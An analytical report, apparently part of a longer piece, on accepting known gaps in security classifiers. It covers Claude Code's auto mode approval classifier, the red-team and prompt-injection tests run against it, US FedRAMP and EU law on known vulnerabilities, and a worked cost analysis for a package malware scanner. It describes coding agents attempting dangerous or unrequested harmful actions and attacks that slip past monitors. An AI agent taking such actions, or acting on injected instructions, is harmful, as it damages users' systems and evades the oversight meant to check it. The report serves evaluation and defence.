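Claude Code originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these prompts, and that those who tired of them could turn off all the checks. In March 2026, Anthropic offered auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place.

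Anthropic published the classifier's miss rates when it released the agents. The classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions inside the company, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The 17% figure is rough because, with only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

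Anthropic could have missed fewer dangerous actions by using only the system's stricter first check, which missed 6.6% of the real dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. A false alarm usually does little harm, because Claude looks for another way to do the task, but Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The stricter check would soon have brought back the prompts that auto mode was meant to replace. At a false alarm rate of 8.5%, a session of harmless work would reach 20 blocks after about 235 actions, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%.

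Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) dates the first preview, for Team subscribers, to 24 March and general availability to 10 July. At the preview, the company advised people to use auto mode in isolated environments, where a mistake can do little damage. On 14 August, it made auto mode the default for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers and developers who pay by use had to opt in at first, so that administrators had time to review the change. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later version starts in auto mode on every plan.

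Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) sets out the evidence for the decision. In the main experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands.

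The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

### One round of attack and repair

Before the change, Anthropic also gave the AI safety company Apollo Research two weeks to attack the classifier. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, then shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic and recommended fixes. After Anthropic made its changes, Apollo tested the classifier again, partly on attacks it had withheld.

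The repaired classifier caught about half of the secret attacks it had missed before, but it now missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Because Anthropic couldn't have trained on the secret set, the result on that set is better evidence of a general repair than OpenAI's result for GPT-5.6, which covered one jailbreak the company already knew about. That result also shows that Anthropic's repair was only partly general, since about half of the earlier misses on the secret set remained.

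The new misses matter when a team decides whether to repair a gap just before release. Suppose 120 of 1,000 attacks get through. A repair like this one stops 60 of them but lets in about 18 others, so the total drops to about 78. That is much lower, but a customer who worries most about one of those 18 attacks is worse off. A team that retests only the attacks it meant to fix would not notice the new misses.

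Anthropic cautions that the attacks were designed to find failures, so 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use. The company repaired the classifier once, then made auto mode the default with the miss rate at 7%. It doesn't explain why it stopped after one round of repair, and it gives no new false alarm rate for the repaired classifier, which would help readers judge whether a second round was worthwhile.

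### Whether reflexive approval is the right comparison

Anthropic had anticipated this argument in March, when it wrote that whether 17% is acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against". It considered auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully reviewed every action.

The August experiment compares auto mode with people who click through prompts, and there is good evidence that many users do. Users approved 97% of prompts by then, but that is weak evidence by itself, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The stronger evidence is that testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

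The testers may still have been less careful than real users, since they had no project of their own to lose, though knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful. Either way, real users would need a catch rate several times the testers' 13.6% to match the classifier's 89%.

Users might pay more attention to approval requests if Claude Code asked less often. They reject 39% of the whole plans it presents for approval, so they evidently read some requests, particularly infrequent ones that require a real decision. The experiment compared the classifier with a design that asks about dozens or hundreds of small steps, so it can't rule out that people would do well with five prompts a day about the riskiest ones. Anthropic retains some human review by advising people to check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

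Many users were already working without permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all checks off, and about 48% of people using Claude Code from the command line had saved rules that allowed practically any command. Without the classifier, the miss rate for these users would have been close to 100%, rather than 11%.

The comparison is less favourable for a careful minority. If an engineer catches 95% of dangerous commands, auto mode more than doubles her miss rate, from 5% to 11%. While auto mode was optional, she could decide whether to accept that risk. Once it became the default, she had to notice the change and reverse it, unless she had already chosen a different setting. An average improvement can justify a default, but Anthropic then accepts a higher risk on behalf of these users, and its advice about high-stakes work helps only those who read it.

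Harm could also increase despite a lower miss rate if agents attempt many more actions. Anthropic says auto mode lets Claude work for longer, and that business customers who use it complete about 25% more proposed code changes. In the experiment, people let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier did, so agents would have to attempt almost eight times as many dangerous commands to cancel the benefit.

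Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Comparing these rates is difficult because the systems may flag one mode more often than the other. If they flag 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, the flagged sessions would include about six harmful ones per 10,000 in manual mode and seven in auto mode. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

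### What zero successes in 720 attempts supports

The planted commands tested whether the classifier recognises a dangerous action. To measure prompt injection, Anthropic hired an outside company, Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios that it kept secret from Anthropic, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own coding agent with automatic review, 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded.

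A measured rate of zero is compatible with a range of true rates. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no success in 720 attempts is (1 − p)^720. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^720 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.4%

Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation. If the true rate were above 0.4%, a perfect score would have been unlikely.

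Ten attempts at one scenario are not independent, though. An agent that resists an attack once will probably resist it again, so later attempts add less information. The correlation between repeats, ρ, is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always give the same result. With ten repeats per scenario, 720 attempts are equivalent to 720 / (1 + 9ρ) independent ones.

| Correlation between repeats | Effective number of attempts | 95% upper bound |
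|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

A test with no successes can't show which row applies. Readers could make a better guess if they knew how many scenarios produced the 42 successes against GPT-5.6 Sol. If only five or six did, the repeats are closely correlated and the bound for Claude is nearer 4%. Pooling the results for the three Claude models doesn't help much, because all three faced the same 72 scenarios.

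The difference matters at a 1% success rate, which Anthropic itself described as a meaningful risk. If 1% of scenarios always succeeded, a test of 72 scenarios would show no success nearly half the time, however often the testers repeated each one. To lower the upper bound to 0.1%, Trajectory Labs would need about 3,000 different scenarios.

The result is also weak evidence about auto mode's classifier. With the approval checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks to stop. That rate would be two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. Most of the protection in this test apparently came from the models, and Anthropic advises treating the results as a measurement of the underlying model.

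These bounds apply only to attacks like those in the test. Trajectory Labs had refined its scenarios against an older model, Opus 4.7, so nobody had adapted the attacks to the newer models. A real attacker can adapt to the current model, as the UK AI Security Institute's testers did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that the classifier is better than constant prompts but pointed to the 11% it missed and asked for more independent confirmation of the zero. In *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, Constantin (2026) wrote that an outside researcher later reported a successful attack outside the test set, and that Anthropic told him the behaviour was working as designed.

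That reply resembles Microsoft's position on User Account Control. In both cases, customers who need a firmer limit have to add their own. Willison wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, so that even an attacker whose injection succeeds can steal or destroy little. But the agent then can't do work that requires that access, such as updating a live database.

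## Government rules: US federal authorisation and European product law

Anthropic decided for itself that a classifier with a 7% miss rate in an adversarial test was good enough to be the default. Companies that sell to the US government or in the European Union have less freedom. In the United States, a federal official decides whether an agency may use a system with known flaws. In the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act will soon bar makers from launching products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, even if the makers would accept the risk.

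### Authorisation to operate

Before a US federal agency runs any information system, its authorising official must accept the remaining risk, including known flaws, by signing an authorisation to operate. Flaws the agency intends to repair go into a plan of action and milestones. FedRAMP's *Agency Plans of Action and Milestones* traces these plans to early guidance from the White House budget office, which had agencies list each weakness, make someone responsible for it, estimate the resources needed and set milestones.

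Suppose an agency's malware filter can't open one kind of compressed file. The official might authorise the filter on the condition that the mail team blocks that file type by 1 March and installs a better version of the filter by 1 June. If the better version isn't installed by then, the missed deadline shows the official that the agency is exposed to the risk for longer than planned, which wouldn't be visible if the official had accepted the risk with no end date.

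### Exceptions in the older FedRAMP process

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, certifies cloud services so that each agency doesn't have to repeat the whole security assessment. In mid-2026, most certified services still used its older process, in which they scanned for flaws every month and reported the open ones in a plan of action. They had 30 days to deal with a high-risk flaw, according to RegScale, which sells compliance software.

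A provider that couldn't meet a deadline had to request an exception, called a deviation. GitLab's *FedRAMP Vulnerability Deviation Request Procedure* describes three kinds.

| Exception | What the provider claims | What it has to show |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | The scanner reported a flaw that isn't there | Technical evidence that the flaw is absent |
| Risk adjustment | The flaw is less severe in this system than its published score | Compensating controls that make an attack less likely or less harmful |
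| Operational requirement | A fix would break the service or make it less available, or the supplier refuses to issue one | A reason that holds after reviewers have looked for alternatives |

GitLab, which runs a platform for writing and storing software, allowed two business days for a technical review of each request and two more for a compliance review. The agency's authorizing official then had up to 30 days to decide. GitLab could not accept the risk itself. Its staff had to apply before a deadline was in danger, to leave time for another solution if the official refused.

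According to GitLab, FedRAMP would not approve an operational requirement (a request to leave a flaw in place) for a High flaw, but the provider could first apply to have the severity lowered. In an invented example, a flaw in a document converter scores 8.1 out of 10, which is High, and the available fix would break the service. The provider moves the converter to an isolated machine with no access to customer files. The score falls to 5.4, and the provider can now request an operational requirement.

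This two-step procedure makes the provider reduce the harm before anyone accepts what remains. It also gives the provider a reason to argue in writing for a lower score, so it matters that an official outside the company makes the final decision.

### The 2026 reform replaces permission with disclosure

FedRAMP first proposed new rules in August 2025 and planned to make them mandatory in June 2027. In June 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a directive that changed how civilian agencies decide which flaws to fix first. It tells them to consider whether a system is exposed, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether the attack can be automated and how much control it gives the attacker. Depending on the answers, an agency has 3, 14 or 60 days to fix the flaw, or can wait for the next scheduled upgrade, according to VPN Central's *CISA Requires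 Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities*.

FedRAMP (2026) concluded that monthly scanning no longer gave agencies enough assurance and brought its deadline forward to 7 December 2026. It will revoke the certification of any service that doesn't follow the new rules by 7 March 2027.

Under FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026), a provider rates each flaw from N0 to N5 by the harm it could do to agencies. The provider also judges whether an attacker could probably exploit the flaw and whether data from the internet can reach it. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) sets deadlines for each combination of these ratings and judgements. The table gives the deadlines for Class C, the second-highest of four assurance levels.

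| Rating and expected harm | Likely exploitable, reachable from the internet | Likely exploitable, not reachable | Not likely exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5: debilitating for several agencies | 2 days | 4 days | 16 days |
| N4: debilitating for one agency or disruptive for several | 4 days | 8 days | 64 days |
| N3: disruptive for one agency | 16 days | 32 days | 128 days |
| N2: narrow effects | 48 days | 128 days | 192 days |

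These deadlines are recommendations, and a provider can meet them with a partial fix that lowers the flaw's rating. But if the provider hasn't removed the flaw or made its risk negligible within 192 days, or has decided that it never will, it must label the flaw "accepted" and explain why.

The provider therefore no longer needs an official's approval before it leaves a flaw unfixed. The agency still decides whether to keep using the service. If it keeps using the service despite a flaw that affects the agency's risk, it may record that decision in its own plan of action. FedRAMP now tells agencies not to ask cloud providers to write these plans for them.

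Neither set of rules defines a severity rating at which a flaw cannot be accepted, so nothing directly replaces the old rule against operational exceptions for High flaws. The closest substitute is a recommendation that Class C and D providers treat N4 and N5 flaws that are likely exploitable and reachable from the internet as security incidents until they have reduced them to N3.

FedRAMP also suggests that agencies normally review only overdue and accepted flaws rated above N2. This saves officials from reading hundreds of minor entries, but it makes the provider's ratings more important. If a provider rates a flaw N2 when it should be N3, the government may never review it. FedRAMP warns that providers who recklessly or deliberately dismiss flaws as unlikely to be exploited risk their certification.

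### How the federal rules treat a classifier's gap

A known gap in a classifier that protects a certified service almost certainly counts as a vulnerability. FedRAMP (2026) uses a definition from US law that covers any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help someone defeat security controls. FedRAMP adds that the weakness may be intentional, so a provider can't exclude a gap by calling it a design choice.

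To decide whether a flaw is likely exploitable, the provider considers what a likely attacker who knows about it could do, so keeping the flaw secret does not affect this decision. In terms of the code library's formula, the decision depends on b, the chance that the bypass works, and not on q, the share of attackers who use it. The provider should still weigh how easily attackers could learn of the flaw, as one of eight factors in its wider evaluation.

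A classifier bypass can also make other flaws more urgent. A provider may stop treating a flaw as reachable from the internet once a filter, often a web firewall, blocks the inputs that trigger it. If the team then learns of a bypass that gets those inputs past the filter, the flaw is reachable again, and for a flaw rated N3 the recommended period shrinks from 32 days to 16. A team that finds a bypass should therefore review every flaw it downgraded because of that filter.

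The provider's records must also be accurate, because FedRAMP treats an outdated description of a security control as itself a vulnerability. If the team knows that a scanner skips some uploads but the records describe it as inspecting every one, the team must correct the records even if it doesn't fix the scanner.

Because publishing a gap may help attackers, FedRAMP requires providers to tell agencies enough to judge the risk but forbids them from irresponsibly disclosing specifics that would probably lead to an attack. For a classifier, this would usually mean describing the kind of input that gets through and the harm it could do, without supplying a working example.

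### The Cyber Resilience Act

Few customers have an authorizing official to check products for them. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act instead puts duties on the makers of hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), makers have had to report certain vulnerabilities and incidents since 11 September 2026, and most of their other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

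The most important rule for a release is in Annex I. Where applicable, and on the basis of a cybersecurity risk assessment, the European Parliament and Council's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* requires makers to put products on the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use under practical operational conditions, so a flaw that works only in an artificial laboratory setup shouldn't stop a release.

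Makers have to judge exploitability case by case. According to Sorena's *Known Exploitable Vulnerabilities at Launch*, which summarises answers from the European Commission, they may take existing compensating controls into account. The rule applies when the maker places the product on the market. A maker that later finds its product broke the rule at launch must take corrective action without delay (Sorena, *FAQ item index*).

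The risk assessment gives makers some discretion, but less than companies usually have. In guidance published in July 2026, the Commission says makers must measure risk against an appropriate level of cybersecurity, not against their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. If the available measures can't reduce a risk far enough, a maker may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose.

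A warning in the manual may not be enough either. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), from the security consultancy SCHUTZWERK, gives the example of a control system whose maker tells customers to operate it only in trusted networks. That instruction doesn't replace a login on the control interface. A product's intended purpose can include a protected environment, but only if that environment is real and documented and the instructions support secure use.

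This limits the use of the cost rule from the first section, by which the quick fix for the code scanner was not worth making. Under the Act, a maker could not leave the gap open merely because closing it would be expensive. It would have a better argument if it argued that the fix's false alarms would lead customers to switch the scanner off, leaving them less secure.

### Which classifiers the Act covers

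The Act mainly covers software that people download or install. Software that runs only on the maker's servers usually falls outside it, so the classifiers behind a browser-based chatbot probably do too. But remote software counts as part of a product if the product's maker developed it, it processes data at a distance, and the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it. A cloud classifier that approves an installed coding agent's commands could meet all these conditions.

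Free, open-source software is generally not "placed on the market" in the Act's sense unless its maker earns money from it in certain ways. The volunteers behind the OWASP Core Rule Set would therefore probably not have the duties of a commercial maker. A company that sells a firewall containing their rules would still have to make sure that its whole product complies and exercise due diligence over the rules.

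Antivirus programs face stricter checks than most software. In draft guidance from March 2026, the European Commission gave the example of an antivirus program whose maker may assess it internally if they apply an officially recognised standard to its main function. An outside body must do the assessment if the maker doesn't use such a standard, a common specification or a suitable certificate. As of late July 2026, the EU had not formally cited any such standard, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026).

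### Whether a known gap is an exploitable vulnerability

Whether a classifier bypass counts as a vulnerability has to be judged from the Act's definitions, because neither Orrick nor SCHUTZWERK mentions classifiers that miss attacks in its account of the Commission's guidance. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, including any weakness or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. A malware scanner exists to stop malicious code, so a reliable bypass is a weakness in its most important function. A maker whose own tests show that a bypass works 95% of the time at normal settings would struggle to argue that attackers couldn't use it in practice.

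But the definition can't sensibly include every miss. Antivirus makers know on the day of release that some malware will get through. If every known kind of miss were an exploitable vulnerability, nobody could lawfully launch an antivirus program in the EU. Lawmakers are unlikely to have intended that, since they created a category for these products. A miss also doesn't necessarily compromise the scanner itself, which may be working as designed while the damage happens on another machine.

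The rule most clearly covers an input that switches off the classifier's checks, which the Core Rule Set team treated as critical in its bug bounty. It is least likely to cover the ordinary miss rate. Attacks that the product doesn't try to detect are harder to classify, and the answer may depend on the product's intended purpose. If a maker sells a scanner for Python source code and clearly states that it doesn't inspect compiled programs, a missed compiled program is outside that purpose. But if the maker advertises that the scanner "stops malicious packages" and mentions the exception only in a footnote, the exception looks more like the disclaimers that SCHUTZWERK warns about.

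From December 2027, a cautious maker should therefore treat a repeatable bypass of an advertised function as a release blocker unless the risk assessment justifies shipping with it. The Commission's guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Compensating controls may not remove the need to fix a bypass before release. Even with the code library's isolated test machine, the bypass worked 19% of the time, so an attacker would need about five tries on average to get in. The library's operator ran that machine, so the scanner's maker could rely on one only if the product's documented setup included it.

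### The difference one week can make

Finished software is placed on the market once, when the maker first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU. Later downloads of the same version don't count as new placements, and neither do updates unless they substantially modify the product. The maker may therefore have to postpone a launch if someone reports a bypass a week before it. If the report arrives a week after launch, the launch rule no longer applies, and the maker has to deal with the bypass under its duty to handle vulnerabilities during the support period, which normally lasts at least five years.

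This gives makers a reason to search less thoroughly for vulnerabilities before a release, just as a ban on releasing AI models with known universal jailbreaks would. The Act partly counters this incentive by requiring effective and regular tests throughout the support period. A maker that avoided testing before launch would probably find the vulnerability soon afterwards and have to fix it with its customers' knowledge.

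Products already on sale by 11 December 2027 don't have to meet the launch rule unless they are later substantially modified, but the reporting duties already apply to them. Once a maker learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it has 24 hours to alert the authorities and 72 hours, counted from the same moment, to give them more detail. Its last report is due no more than 14 days after a fix becomes available.

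The reporting deadline starts only once the maker is reasonably certain that someone is exploiting the vulnerability in its product. Most of picklescan's recorded flaws have a public exploit, but that alone wouldn't require even a company selling such a scanner to report them. The company probably would have to report the first confirmed attack that used one of these flaws, if the bypass counts as a vulnerability.

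A maker that ships with a known gap therefore needs monitoring that can distinguish real attacks from researchers' tests. It should also record when it became reasonably certain that attackers were exploiting the gap. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the EU's reporting platform does not yet have a field for when a maker became aware of active exploitation, so the maker must be able to prove this from its own records.

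### Acceptable risk in the EU's rules for AI

The EU's AI Act uses a more flexible test for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help employers choose job applicants. Under Article 9, the provider must reduce risks until the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, is "judged to be acceptable". The Act sets no numerical limit, but the provider must test the system against measures and probability thresholds that the provider defined beforehand, like the code library's daily limit.

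The EU has postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

Most security classifiers will probably not be high-risk systems. Under a recital in the Act, components used solely for cybersecurity do not count as high-risk safety components of critical infrastructure. The duty matters more for a classifier inside a high-risk system. For example, an employer's hiring system might use one to catch applicants who hide instructions in their CVs. The provider would then have to consider the filter's known gaps when judging whether the hiring system's residual risk is acceptable.

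Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have signed. Signatories must set criteria in advance for deciding whether a severe risk, such as help with cyberattacks, is acceptable. The criteria must include measurable levels of capability and allow for errors in the developer's estimates. If a model fails them, the developer must reduce the risk before releasing the model, and may have to restrict or withdraw it if it is already available.

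The jailbreak severity scales from Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum don't include a level at which a release must stop. A developer could use its criteria under the Code to add one, but it doesn't have to, because the measurable levels that the Code requires are levels of capability. A company could set a precise capability threshold and still describe the necessary safeguards in words as general as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize".

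### Who decides, and what nobody may accept

| Rules | Who decides | What they must write down | What they may not accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older FedRAMP process | The agency's authorizing official | A plan of action and evidence for each exception | A High flaw left open for operational reasons, unless its severity is lowered first |
| FedRAMP from December 2026 | The provider decides what to fix, and the agency decides whether to use the service | The rating of each accepted flaw and the reason for leaving it | No rating is ruled out |
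| Cyber Resilience Act | The maker, subject to checks by regulators and sometimes an outside assessor | A risk assessment, technical documentation and user instructions | A known exploitable vulnerability at launch |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, subject to similar checks | A risk management record and tests against thresholds set beforehand | A residual risk that isn't judged acceptable |
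| Code of Practice | The developer | Acceptance criteria set in advance | A risk that fails those criteria |

Of the rules that apply or will soon apply, only the Cyber Resilience Act sets a limit that the company can't adjust to suit its own tolerance. Customers who can't inspect a product benefit most from such a limit. But the maker is the first to judge whether a vulnerability is exploitable, and may be the only one who knows the vulnerability exists.

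A federal agency, which would suffer much of the harm itself, can demand evidence, add its own controls or stop using the service. But it decides only for its own systems, which does little to protect the general public. For Fable 5, the US government resorted to an export control order. Under the AI Act and the Code, the developer decides what risk is acceptable, while others bear most of it. Written criteria are most useful there if outsiders can read them and compare them with the test results.

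## A worked decision: a code scanner with a known gap

Working through one decision with numbers makes it easier to write acceptance criteria. Suppose a package registry, a public library of software, is about to release a new scanner. The scanner's developers know it usually misses malicious code hidden in strings or comments, because it treats that text as data. A proper fix will take 42 days. Until then, the registry could use a crude rule that sends any package with suspicious strings or comments to a human reviewer.

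Every figure in this table is assumed.

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Packages submitted per day | 10,000 |
| Malicious packages among them | 5 |
| Ordinary attacks that the scanner misses | 5% |
| Attacks hidden in strings or comments that it misses | 95% |
| Attackers who use the gap | 20% |
| Time until a proper fix | 42 days |
| Harmless packages that the crude rule sends to review | 200 per day |
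| Missed gap attacks that the crude rule sends to review | 90% |
| Malicious packages that a human reviewer misses | 10% |
| Cost of each extra review, including the publisher's delay | $10 |

### How close the assumptions are to real registries

The volumes resemble those of the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public registry for Python. PyPI's review of the year (2025) counted more than 3.9 million new files, or about 10,700 a day, and more than 2,000 malware reports, or about 5.5 a day. Some reports are wrong, and counts of malicious packages are lower. The security company ReversingLabs found 891 on PyPI in 2025, or about 2.4 a day, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026). *MalGuard* (2025) ran a detector on every package uploaded over 39 days and confirmed 113 malicious ones, or about three a day. These counts omit undetected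 malware, so five a day is plausible.

Real scanners also have gaps this large. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 detection tools on packages from npm, the main JavaScript registry. GuardDog, one of the best, caught 90% of the malicious packages overall but only 7% of those that built and ran code at run time.

The share of attackers who use the gap is the least certain figure. Guo and colleagues found some form of evasion in 19.7% of 6,420 malicious packages, and in 22.1% of those from 2024 and 2025. But many evasion techniques are unrelated to this gap. The closest match is building and running code at run time, which only 149 of the packages (2.3%) did. On that evidence, 20% is too high for attackers today.

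It may not be too high for attackers after the release. Guo and colleagues think most attackers don't bother with evasion because npm doesn't scan packages before publication, so a registry that starts scanning gives them a reason to start evading. Their collection also contains only detected malware, which probably leaves out some of the best-hidden packages.

### What the scanner replaces

With no check, all 210 malicious packages submitted over the 42 days get in. The effective miss rate formula from the first section gives the scanner a miss rate of 23%, so it lets in about 48, 40 of which use the gap. Releasing it now keeps out about 162 malicious packages that would get in during a delay.

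For a registry with no other check, this result doesn't depend on the 20%, because the scanner would still stop 5% of attackers even if every attacker used the gap. *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (Vu, Newman and Meyers, 2022) reports a similar view among PyPI's administrators, based on interviews with people who had worked on PyPI's malware checks. The administrators considered misses acceptable because even a weak scanner would help filter out the steady stream of low-effort attacks.

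The answer changes if the registry wants the scanner to replace human reviewers who read every package. They miss 10%, so only 21 malicious packages would have got in, and the scanner lets in 27 more. Let q again be the share of attackers who use the gap. The scanner and the reviewers are equally good when:

5% + 90% × q = 10%, which gives q ≈ 5.6%

The real figures of 2.3% and 19.7% lie on either side of that point, so they don't show whether the scanner would do better than the reviewers. Since q will probably rise once attackers notice the scanner, the registry should keep its reviewers until the fix is ready.

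It can still start using the scanner now, because the gap is only a reason to delay replacing the reviewers. If the scanner and the reviewers both check every package and their errors are independent, only about five malicious packages get past both. Reviewers may pay less attention to packages that the scanner has passed, but the combination would do worse than reviewers alone only if they missed more than 43% of the malicious packages that the scanner passed.

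Few registries of this size could afford such reviewers. Reading 10,000 packages at five minutes each takes more than 100 people a full eight-hour day. A company's internal registry gets far fewer submissions, so it is more likely to have such reviewers, and the percentages would be the same there.

### The price of the crude rule

The crude rule uses human reviewers only where the scanner is weak. It sends them 90% of the gap attacks the scanner missed, and they catch 90% of those, so 81% of the missed gap attacks are stopped. The effective miss rate falls from 23% to 7.6%.

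| Option | Malicious packages let in over 42 days | Harmless packages that people must read |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 210 | 0 |
| Scanner alone | 48 | 0 |
| Reviewers alone | 21 | About 420,000 |
| Scanner with the crude rule | 16 | 8,400 |
| Scanner and reviewers on every package | 5 | About 420,000 |

As long as fewer than about 38% of attackers use the gap, the scanner with the crude rule does better than reviewers alone, and people read only 2% as many harmless packages.

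The rule costs $84,000 over the 42 days and stops 32 more malicious packages than the scanner alone. That is about $2,600, or 260 harmless packages reviewed, for each additional malicious package stopped.

The cost is based on five minutes of a reviewer's time per package, which is longer than some published figures. The experts who checked the collection used by Guo and colleagues spent about 287 hours on 7,787 packages, or 2.2 minutes each. Socket, which sells package security tools, says that of the malware reports PyPI resolved within a day, over 95% took less than a minute to handle. In both cases, though, a tool or a researcher had already pointed out the suspicious code, and showing that an unusual package is harmless probably takes longer.

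Reviewing 200 packages a day at five minutes each would take nearly 17 hours. PyPI's administrators told Vu and colleagues in 2022 that they would spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports, enough for four such reviews. They also considered a false alarm rate of even 0.01% too high, which here would be one harmless package a day. The crude rule's rate is 2%. A registry run by volunteers therefore can't use the rule unless it finds money for staff. Without reviewers, the rule would hold back 200 harmless packages a day, and 8,400 would be waiting by the time the fix arrived.

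### When one miss costs far more than another

Whether the crude rule is worth the extra reviews depends on how much harm a missed package causes. The table adds that harm to the cost of those reviews.

| Average harm per missed package | No check | Scanner alone | Scanner with the crude rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $210,000 | $48,000 | $100,000 |
| $10,000 | $2,100,000 | $483,000 | $244,000 |
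| $50,000 | $10,500,000 | $2,415,000 | $883,000 |

The scanner alone is cheapest when the average harm is below about $2,600, and the crude rule is worth adding above that. The table leaves out the scanner's ordinary false alarms, which can be rare. *MalGuard* wrongly flagged 31 of 64,348 packages. At that rate, the scanner here would raise about five false alarms a day.

The average is hard to estimate because most malicious packages do little damage and a few do a great deal. The administrators told Vu and colleagues that many malicious packages have almost no downloads once automated copying of the registry is excluded. By contrast, PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an attack on litellm, a package people install 15 to 20 million times a week. Attackers added malware that steals passwords and keys, and the malicious versions had over 119,000 downloads in about two and a half hours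 before PyPI quarantined them.

Suppose 99 of every 100 missed packages cause $500 of harm and the remaining one causes $5 million. The average harm per missed package is then about $50,000, nearly all of it from the rare case. Over 42 days, the chance of at least one $5 million loss is 88% with no check, 38% with the scanner alone and 15% with the crude rule. An operator who looked only at typical packages would estimate the harm at $500 each and leave the rule off.

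The registry can also apply the rule only where a disaster is most likely. If ten of the 200 harmless packages a day are new versions of widely used software, reviewing only those takes 50 minutes a day and costs $4,200 over the period. Attackers could still use the gap in obscure packages, but a human would review an attack like the one on litellm.

### What the acceptance record should contain

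Suppose the registry has no existing check and estimates the average harm at $1,000. It decides to release the scanner alone, review new versions of widely used packages by hand, and keep the full crude rule ready. Its record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Gap | The scanner misses about 95% of attacks hidden in strings or comments. Test results attached. |
| Affected users | Anyone who installs a package submitted before the fix, especially systems that always fetch the newest version |
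| Expected result | About 48 malicious packages let in over 42 days, against 210 with no check |
| Compensating controls | Manual review for widely used packages and a second scanner for everything already accepted, with a named person responsible for each |
| Owner | The head of operations, who can pay for reviewers and switch on the crude rule |
| Expiry date | Day 42 |
| Conditions for withdrawal | The events that end reliance on the scanner alone, and what happens next |

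The entry on affected users should include how they are exposed. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of litellm installations fetched the latest version automatically, so those systems could receive the malware without anyone choosing to update.

The record should also name the kind of decision. The documentation of defectdojo-api-generated, a program for working with the flaw tracker DefectDojo, lists five: accept the risk, avoid it, mitigate it with compensating controls, fix it, or transfer it to someone else. Releasing the scanner alone accepts the gap, while adding the crude rule mitigates it. A team that records "mitigate" has to list the controls, so someone can later check that they exist. Under GitLab's *Security and Technology Policy Exception Process*, the owner of a security policy does this check before granting an exception.

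Default expiry dates may be too late. CloudBees' *Triage security findings* requires a written justification and approval from an organisation's owner, but sets a default expiry of 90 days. If the fix were delayed and nobody looked at the record again until day 90, the gap would let in about 43 more malicious packages between day 42 and day 90.

If someone gives an expired risk acceptance a new date in DefectDojo, the software replaces that date with one 90 days away, unless an administrator has changed the default. A manager who meant to allow one more week has to edit the record again. DefectDojo also leaves accepted flaws out of its metrics, so a dashboard could show no open problems while attackers were using the gap.

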